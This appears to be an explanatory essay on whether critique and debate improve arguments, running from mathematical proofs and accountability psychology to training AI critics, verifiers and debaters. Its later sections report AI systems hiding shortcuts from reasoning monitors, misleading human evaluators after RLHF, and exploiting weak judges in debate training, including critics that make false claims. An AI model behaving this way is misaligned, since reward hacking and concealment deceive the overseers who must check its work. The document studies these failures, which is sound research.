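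Scientific American puts the proof of the classification of finite simple groups at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors. The magazine's 1985 article *The Enormous Theorem* treated the proof as finished, but it still had a serious gap because one large case relied on an incomplete manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, treats trust and consensus as part of the proof's history. Few readers could have checked more than a fraction of the proof. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that some mathematicians were still rewriting it.

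Computers can check proofs more strictly than human readers can. Software confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a plausible but incomplete step will not pass. In 2012, after six years of work, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early and central step in the classification. They describe it in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013). The theorem's original proof filled 255 pages, less than 3% of the whole classification.

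Experts can't be expected to catch every mistake in a proof as long as the full classification. If one page in a hundred contained a slip, a 15,000-page proof would have about 150 of them. The theorem could still hold if every slip was repairable. But for mathematicians to be 95% sure that the proof had no fatal error, the rate of fatal errors would have to be no more than about one per 290,000 pages, assuming they occur independently.

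Experts could hardly have reached that standard by careful reading alone, and they probably had other reasons to trust the result. Specialists understood the overall strategy, knew many examples, and used the theorem in other work, where a missing group might have caused noticeable problems. They could also repair a local mistake without changing the conclusion. They recognised the largest known gap themselves, though filling it took decades.

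The theorem survived the discovery and repair of that gap, which is some reassurance about expert judgement. But this is only one theorem, and a famous one that many people had reason to examine. An obscure proof may have fewer readers and no such outside checks. The case also suggests that experts can be right to accept a conclusion before the argument for it is complete. That is enough for someone who needs only the theorem, but a new proof that relies on an unfinished intermediate step may fail.

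### Whether anyone can show the answer, and when

Laughlin's conditions account for much of the difference between the puzzle-solvers, the mathematicians and the forecasters. Puzzle-solvers arguing about cards and mathematicians arguing about groups share a standard of proof, even if they sometimes misapply it. The forecasters had no shared standard for judging the risk of extinction from AI. Where the evidence suggested a common method, they agreed without needing to persuade each other. For instance, experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, probably because the record of past impacts gives a reasonable starting point for an estimate.

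Argument also changed minds on some smaller points within the tournament. Karger saw people revise a forecast after someone reminded them of a fact they had forgotten. One sceptic thought it was a mystery how AI could ever understand causality. After McCluskey referred him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he accepted that the problem might be solvable. In both cases, the listener could check the point without adopting the speaker's view of the future.

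A question may also have a definite answer that comes too late to correct anyone. Wason's puzzle takes minutes to explain. The forecasters learned within three years that they had been wrong about the mathematics medal. Mathematicians took about two decades to fill the gap in the classification after declaring the proof finished. To test their forecasts of extinction by 2100 any sooner, the forecasters have to use related questions, and the collaboration found none that would settle much of the disagreement by 2030.

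## Does revising an argument under objection improve it?

The forecasters barely changed their conclusions, but criticism can change an argument without changing its conclusion. Authors can repair faults after someone objects, or beforehand because they expect objections. Experiments in which debaters defend fixed answers can't detect either kind of repair.

### Expecting to be questioned

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people think when they expect to have to justify their views. He found that some look for flaws in their own reasoning before anyone else can, which he called preemptive self-criticism.

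Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and the researchers told some of this second group that the other person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Some people wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the rest wrote them down afterwards.

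Trained coders scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1, while someone who supported it for the most disgusting crimes but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity, thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
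| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People wrote the most complex thoughts when they expected to face someone with unknown views and had not yet taken a position themselves. Once they had taken one, the same expectation made their thoughts simpler than those of people who answered anonymously, apparently because they were busy thinking of reasons why they were right. The improvement was small, since a score of 2 indicates only a hint of a second consideration.

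Participants who knew the audience's views tended to move towards them. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, people who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position averaged 4.80 if they were anonymous, 5.49 if they expected a liberal audience and 4.37 if they expected a conservative one. People who stated a position before writing anything down hardly shifted. This suggests that the others probably reasoned their way towards the audience's opinion, rather than adopting it automatically to avoid the effort of an argument, which Tetlock and colleagues had thought possible. An author who knows what the reviewers believe could sincerely reason towards their views in the same way.

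Complex thinking isn't always accurate, and none of these four issues has a correct answer to check against. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) summarises related experiments that did have one. In one, participants predicted how other people had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and more realistic about how often they were right. In a legal task, people who expected to justify their judgments remembered the evidence better and, unlike the others, didn't give too much weight to what they had read first.

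In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people are most likely to criticise their own reasoning when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. They must also believe that the audience is reasonably well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how they reason than about a particular outcome, and has a legitimate reason to ask about their reasoning.

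Each condition rules out an easier way of coping. People who know what the audience thinks can simply agree with it, those who think it is ignorant can rely on a plausible excuse, and those who consider its questions illegitimate may resist or stop trying. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, worry about this last response in schools, where many teachers distrust the statistical models that rate them by their pupils' progress.

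These conditions seldom occur together. Tetlock told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* adds that his studies left out self-interest and strong emotions, and quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who doubts that people will think open-mindedly when they need to reach a particular conclusion. Authors usually have a stake in their conclusions. The two 1989 experiments didn't vary how much the audience knew, so they provide no direct evidence that a well-informed audience has a better effect than an ignorant one.

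### Thinking harder about the wrong things

Even self-critical thinking can make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked students to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The average grade was 3.0. Some participants also read details that other students had rated as useless for predicting grades. For example, they read that Robert played tennis three or four times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months.

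These details somewhat affected participants who answered anonymously. Their predictions were 0.58 grade points from the average without the details and 0.32 with them. Among participants who expected an interview about their reasoning, the predictions were 0.62 points from the average without the details and 0.11 with them, so those given the details almost ignored how much Robert studied. They worked hard to find a use for the details. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought that his tennis showed energy, which would help them.

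When the extra details were relevant, such as that Robert found his courses extremely interesting, the participants who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the others, so they weren't just being cautious. Expecting questions made them use more information of every kind, but it didn't make them better at recognising which information was useful. They may also have assumed that the researchers had a reason for including the details, although the instructions warned that the information might not help.

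An author who expects hostile readers could make the mistake of adding a qualification for every objection that comes to mind, giving weak objections as much weight as strong ones. A critic could encourage this by raising many irrelevant points.

People at work also don't always respond as the theory predicts. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 people rated someone's job performance. Expecting to answer to a supervisor did not make their thinking more complex, and those who heard that the supervisor had a negative opinion gave lower and less accurate ratings. *Do the Right Thing* reports that advertising professionals in a simulated meeting sometimes emphasised the information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate.

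Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, explain why accountability can change people's conclusions without improving their judgment. Suppose an intelligence analyst has to decide which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. The analyst will suspect more countries if they fear blame for missing a weapons programme, and fewer if they fear blame for false alarms. Unless accountability improves how the analyst gathers or interprets evidence, it can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Similarly, an author who fears critics may publish fewer false claims only because they publish fewer claims overall, including fewer true ones.

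### What to do with a counterexample

Anticipation can fail, and then a critic finds a fault in the finished argument. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described the ways an author can respond in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). The book is mostly a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

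V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces.

The teacher offers a proof. Imagine the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Since one face is missing, the flat network should have V − E + F = 1. Now draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same. Then remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the sum again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1, as required.

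One pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face but no edges or corners. The formula is still true, but this step of the proof is false as stated. The teacher can repair the step by removing triangles only from the outside, in a suitable order, which improves the argument without changing its claim.

Other objections concern the formula itself, because it fails for some solids.

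| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| L-shaped block | 12 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing in the middle of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

A defender of the formula can respond to the picture frame by saying that it isn't really a polyhedron and defining "polyhedron" to exclude it. Lakatos called this monster-barring. Someone who does this every time can never be proved wrong, because any solid that breaks the formula stops counting as a polyhedron. The theorem's wording stays the same, so a reader may not notice that it now covers fewer solids.

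A more candid response is to narrow the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The narrower theorem is true, but it leaves out the L-shaped block, for which the formula also works. It also doesn't explain why the formula fails for the picture frame.

Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that the counterexample breaks. If you cut one face out of a picture frame, you still can't stretch the rest flat. The theorem should therefore apply only to solids whose surface can be flattened this way, which excludes the frame and keeps the L-shaped block. The small cube on top of a larger one shows another hidden assumption. Its surface can be flattened, but the exposed top of the larger cube is a ring. A line drawn across the ring adds an edge without dividing the face in two, so the step with the diagonals fails. The theorem must therefore also exclude solids that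 have a face with a hole in it.

The same choices come up outside mathematics. Suppose a researcher claims a drug cures headaches, and a critic finds patients whose headaches persisted. The researcher might discover that another medicine stops the drug from working, and limit the claim to patients who don't take that medicine. Or the researcher might limit the claim to people under 40, because no failures have turned up among them. A less scrupulous researcher could decide that anyone who didn't recover never had a true headache. Any of these changes leaves the critic without a counterexample, but the researcher learns why the drug failed only in the first case.

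The difference between repairing an argument and evading an objection is unusually easy to see in mathematics. Anyone can check a counterexample such as a picture frame by counting its edges, and a proof has separate steps in which to look for the fault. Changing a definition isn't always an evasion, since a counterexample can show that the old definition was vague. An audience can't judge a revision from the final version alone, because it has to compare the old claim with the new one and ask which step of the argument the change repairs.

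### Manuscripts before and after peer review

In *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, Goodman, Berlin and colleagues (1994) studied 111 manuscripts that the journal had accepted. Expert assessors, who did not know the study's purpose, rated either the submitted or the edited version on 34 aspects of quality. The average rating improved on 33 of them, and the share of ratings of at least 3 out of 5 rose from 75% to about 82%.

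Manuscripts improved most in their discussion of limitations, their generalisations, their reporting of statistical uncertainty, and the tone of their conclusions. In Lakatos's terms, authors had mostly narrowed their claims, which makes a paper more trustworthy even if the research stays the same. Weaker manuscripts improved two to three times as much as stronger ones, although some of them may have been rated low at first by chance.

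This study had no comparison group of authors who revised without reviews, and the journal's editors also worked on the text. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Some manuscripts went to an additional statistics reviewer, and for some the journal also suggested that reviewers use a checklist of what a good report should contain.

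Among the 115 manuscripts in the main analysis, quality improved by 5.5 points more when a statistician was added (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). By comparison, the manuscripts that the journal later rejected had started 15 points below those it accepted. Suggesting the checklist made no significant difference (0.9 points, −0.3 to 2.1). Adding a critic with relevant knowledge apparently helped more than telling the existing critics what to look for.

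But both studies measured how well a paper reports its research, and a clear, modest paper can still reach a false conclusion. Reviewers also miss many serious errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers into which the researchers had inserted nine major errors. On average, reviewers found three or fewer. An author who corrected every error such a reviewer found would still leave about six major errors in the published paper.

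Ordinary peer review also comes after researchers have written down their conclusions and put their names to them, which is when Tetlock and colleagues found that people defend themselves instead of reconsidering. Some journals now offer "registered reports", in which reviewers assess the plan for a study before anyone collects the data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

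*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, which are peer reviewed before the data are collected, with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. This doesn't show that early criticism improves researchers' reasoning. The difference could also arise because journals that promise publication in advance can't favour positive results, or because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of.

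### Critics that invent faults

AI systems can criticise an argument much faster than reviewers can, and before anyone commits to a conclusion. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained some of the first language models to do this. The models criticised summaries of texts. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws, including flaws in summaries that human writers had made deliberately misleading. Larger models could also use their own criticisms to write better summaries. However, the researchers found signs that even large models detected flaws that they did not state.

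In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained an AI system to criticize computer code. They had contractors insert errors into programs and describe them, so the researchers could check whether a critic had found them. On programs with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the AI system's criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time. But the system also reported bugs that did not exist. When a person worked with it, the pair found about as many real bugs as the system did alone and reported fewer false ones.

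Today's models are far more capable, but invented faults still matter, especially if an author revises whenever a critic objects. The accuracy of the revised answers is

accuracy after = accuracy before + share corrected − share spoiled

Revising under objection can help a weak author and harm a strong one, even if the critic is equally accurate with both. In an invented example, a critic objects to 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. When the author reconsiders the answers the critic objected to, half of the wrong ones become right and half of the right ones become wrong. If 60 of 100 answers were right at first, the author corrects 14 and spoils 4.5, so accuracy rises by 9.5 points. If 90 were right at first, the author corrects 3.5 and spoils 6.75, so accuracy falls by about 3 points. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy when more than about 82% of the original answers are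 right.

### Checking that the faults are real

One remedy is to criticise the criticism. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper on a model that writes mathematical proofs. A proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, so checking final answers was not enough to train the model.

They first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a grade. A complete proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. The verifier earned more reward the closer its grade was to a human expert's:

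reward = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if the faults it listed were imaginary. An author who followed its advice would then repair something that wasn't broken. The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a verifier that invented faults no longer earned the full reward.

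The average quality score of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were as accurate as before. The scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The researchers then used the verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. Previously, when a model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. In the new training, the verifier's grade for the proof determined 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the model's self-assessment determined the other 24%. The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

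| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's grade for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model does best by fixing a fault, and if it can't, it does better by reporting the fault than by leaving it out. This encourages the model to look for faults and repair them before it submits the proof. With many attempts and a lot of computing, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

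As the proofs got harder, human experts could no longer grade enough of them. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times, and counted a fault only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. If no examination produced a confirmed fault, they treated the proof as correct. By the last two rounds of training, this procedure had replaced human grading altogether. It filters out imaginary faults well, but it gives a flawed proof full marks if every examination misses the flaw.

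### Critics that are too timid or too aggressive

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a critic whenever the revised answer was right. They used small language models on mathematics questions. One model answered a question, another criticised the answer, and the first revised it. They trained only the critic.

Critics that earned a reward for every right final answer rarely talked the author out of a right answer, but they also left too many errors unchallenged. When the researchers gave the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, critics helped the author correct more errors but also persuaded it to abandon right answers. Under both rewards, critics got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

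Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, it also earned a reward when the revised answer was right. The table shows the results when the author and critic were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

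| Critic | Final accuracy, MATH | Critic's verdicts correct, MATH | Final accuracy, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 63.4% |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| Rewarded only for revised answers (CTRL) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 65.0% |
| Two-stage training | 58.4% | 85.2% | 65.8% |

The critic that had only imitated examples made the author about 4 points less accurate on AQuA, so bad criticism can be worse than none. Even after the two-stage training, the critic's mistaken verdicts lowered accuracy. When the researchers told the critic which answers were wrong, so that it only had to explain how to fix them, accuracy on MATH rose from 58.4% to 63.1%.

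On MATH, using the critic was more efficient than generating three times as many answers and taking the most common one, so the criticism itself seems to have helped, not only the extra computation. But Xi and colleagues needed the correct answers to train the critic in both stages, and nobody has correct answers for the questions on which developers most want help.

### Learning from a weaker critic

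Elasky and colleagues found that a critic adds little for a judge if it is no better than the judge at spotting errors, and that a single criticism from a better critic provided most of debate's benefit. An author might be able to use a weaker critic than a judge can. Someone who doesn't understand a proof can still ask whether it covers the case n = 0, and a capable author can work out whether the question matters.

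In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model criticise a stronger model's answers to 60 competition mathematics problems. The weaker model solved 40% of the problems on its first attempt. The stronger model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0% after revision, a gain of only two problems. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow detailed instructions, another strong model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with help from a weaker critic.

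Jin and colleagues tested whether the content of the criticism mattered by reusing some critiques that had led to a correction and others that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

| Procedure | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Each answer's own critique | 90.4% | 90.8% |
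| Helpful critique reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Harmful critique reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

Harmful critiques eliminated the whole benefit on the science questions, but nearly four-fifths of it remained on IFEval. Some questions may have had no harmful critique to reuse, which would make the harmful-critique condition look better. But the result also suggests that a model may gain a lot just from rereading the instructions and trying again. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, so they can't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of trying again.

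The researchers also trained strong models to answer, without a critic, as they would have after reading a good critique. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to about 69%. On a separate set of 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best of ten rounds of training, but fell back to 39.3% by the last. The researchers kept only critiques that were relevant and led to correct revised answers. This filtering required access to the correct answers, though the weak critic didn't have to know them.

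### Removing the fault or removing the evidence

An author can avoid objections by fixing a fault or by removing the passage that reveals it, since critics can object only to what they can see. Monster-barring hides a fault by redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. An AI system in training may also learn to hide faults if its rewards depend on what a critic notices or on whether it convinces a judge.

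Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) reports that during one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning too. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

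Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model had improved much more than it had. The number of shortcuts that such a reader sees is

shortcuts seen = shortcuts taken × share mentioned

so it falls if the model behaves better, and also if it says less. The penalty made no distinction between the two. DeepSeek's rewards do distinguish them, as long as the verifier can find the fault, because a model that admits to a bad proof earns more than one that claims the proof is good.

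Google gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Developers who leave the reasoning alone are more likely to learn about a shortcut from it, and they can then penalise the shortcut itself. But to count the shortcuts the model didn't mention, Google needed a way to detect them that didn't rely on the model's account, and a reader who has only the revised argument has no such check.

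## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates?

Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a training run in which a misapplied penalty made the model less open about its shortcuts. Training a model to win debates carries a similar risk, because the reward depends on what a judge believes. Most debate experiments use models that have already been trained, so they can't show what a model would learn from being rewarded for winning over thousands of debates.

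### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer who lacks the right answers can use a judge's approval as the score. The algorithm then reinforces approved attempts in the same way whether the model was right or the judge made a mistake.

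Over many rounds of training, a small error in the judge can lead a model to give mostly answers that exploit it. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right at first, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong in a way that always convinces the judge. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the ordinary wrong ones. In each round, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

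| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong in ordinary ways | Wrong but always convincing | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 61% |
| 3 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 80% |
| 10 | 76% | 0% | 24% | 85% |
| 20 | 26% | 0% | 74% | 95% |

The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the pattern is common. Training works at first because the judge rejects most ordinary errors. Once those are gone, the only wrong answers left are the ones the judge always accepts, and these replace the right answers. The judge's approval rises throughout, so a developer who saw only the last column would think training was going well.

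Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model scores well without doing the task the score was meant to measure. When the score comes from a judge, reward hacking can take the form of judge exploitation, where the model wins through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In the example, the mix of answers changed but the judge did not get worse at assessing any kind of answer, so a test on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem.

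A critic could prevent this without making the judge reliable on every question. It would only have to expose the convincing wrong answers often enough that the judge accepted them less often than right ones.

### Training on human approval, and training the checker

Models can exploit human judges. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on an automatic score that imitates people's approval, because asking people about every attempt would cost too much. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes models better or only more convincing. They gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer to a QuALITY question, with the passage in front of them. Another 10 people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to check each program a model wrote and could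 run it on their own tests.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they had not become careless, and nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers fooled people far less often, so the fault lay mainly in the score. These models were small by today's standards, but the cause, repeatedly optimising an imperfect score, does not depend on size.

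Training only for correct answers has a different drawback. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found that this training made a model's solutions to school mathematics problems harder to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them.

To keep solutions checkable, the researchers trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model then played two roles. It earned reward as the "helpful prover" when it convinced the verifier with a correct solution, and as the "sneaky prover" when it convinced the verifier with an incorrect one. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and repeated the process.

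Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that passed. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people found its solutions easier to assess. By the end, people could check its solutions about as well as they could check those of the original, less accurate model. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

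The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen settings.

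The verifier read one solution at a time, and the sneaky prover never argued with the helpful one. The deceptive solutions helped only because the researchers could label them as wrong when training the next verifier, which a developer can't do without the right answers.

### A critic that learns alongside the solver

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model without using correct answers or updating the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to be both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

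The solver and the critic split each reward in proportion to the judge's votes. Both reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterwards. Once training ends, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer, who may argue unfairly as long as the solver learns to give answers that withstand the criticism.

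Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned ways to win the judge's approval that had nothing to do with mathematics. One of these appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge's accuracy declined steadily without a critic, but levelled off and stayed stable for much longer with one. The researchers measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

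| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise these peaks by saying that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap:

gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Adding a critic took the solver 45% of the way from its accuracy with the judge alone to its accuracy with the right answers, a gain of about 2 percentage points. The 45% figure doesn't measure how much reward hacking debate prevented. It also compares each method at its peak accuracy, which the researchers could find only because they had the right answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so it matters more to them that accuracy held up after the peak than that the peak was slightly higher.

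The evidence for the higher peak comes from three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the right answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Slower learning could also explain part of the stability. To keep debate training from becoming unstable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly may take longer to discover the judge's errors.

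When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver rewarded for right answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the solver rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. They infer that skill at convincing a judge generalises more easily than skill at mathematics, probably because a model can exploit a judge's weakness on every problem, while a mathematical technique fits only some. If so, even a few questions on which the judge is easily fooled could teach a model to try the same tactics on every problem.

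The rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it eventually stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. Kenton and colleagues say that an instruction is a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to correct.

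### The critic exploits the judge too

The critic also came to ignore its instructions. In some runs, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, so it was free to agree, like the critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. But each vote for the solver reduced the critic's reward. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, whatever its instructions. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem or were merely emphatic.

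In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing more and more, because the judge favoured long critiques. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. It lost whatever it wrote, so it got no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, and training no longer pushed it towards right answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits gave similar results.

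Kenton and colleagues conclude that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Carro and colleagues call debate a promising way to train models but describe preventing this exploitation as an open challenge. Word limits are a crude remedy because they also stop an honest critic from explaining an error that needs 300 words.

The critic seemed able to find errors. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the right answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unresponsive to the critic. Elasky and colleagues had proposed that debate helps only if the judge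 checks what the critic says, and an unresponsive judge would fail that condition.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and had to give its verdict in fewer than 50 words. The solver quickly exploited this judge when there was no critic. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to the normal judge's with a single critique. Replies had made no difference with the normal judge.

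But in the debates before the weakened judge, the critic often made false claims about what the solver had written, and the solver's replies became accusatory. Accuracy still improved, which is enough for someone who will keep only the solver's first answer, but someone who reads the debate to check that answer would be worse off.

### Why other training experiments came out differently

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results, probably because its judge could not see the evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for assigned answers to QuALITY questions, with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Training raised the debater's expected win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training also made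 consultants, which argue without an opponent, more convincing, but it did not make their judges more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also transferred better to a judge not used in training. Their win rates with that judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their original win rates, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Training had apparently taught debaters to be informative, but had taught consultants to please one particular judge.

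However, one-round debates worked as well as two-round ones, so rebuttals probably explain little of the gain. More persuasive debaters supplied more genuine evidence, as they did when Khan and colleagues selected debaters for persuasiveness. In mathematics, a solver can't win by supplying more evidence, because the judge already has the whole problem.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a closer comparison alongside their own work. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make spurious objections, and the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often.

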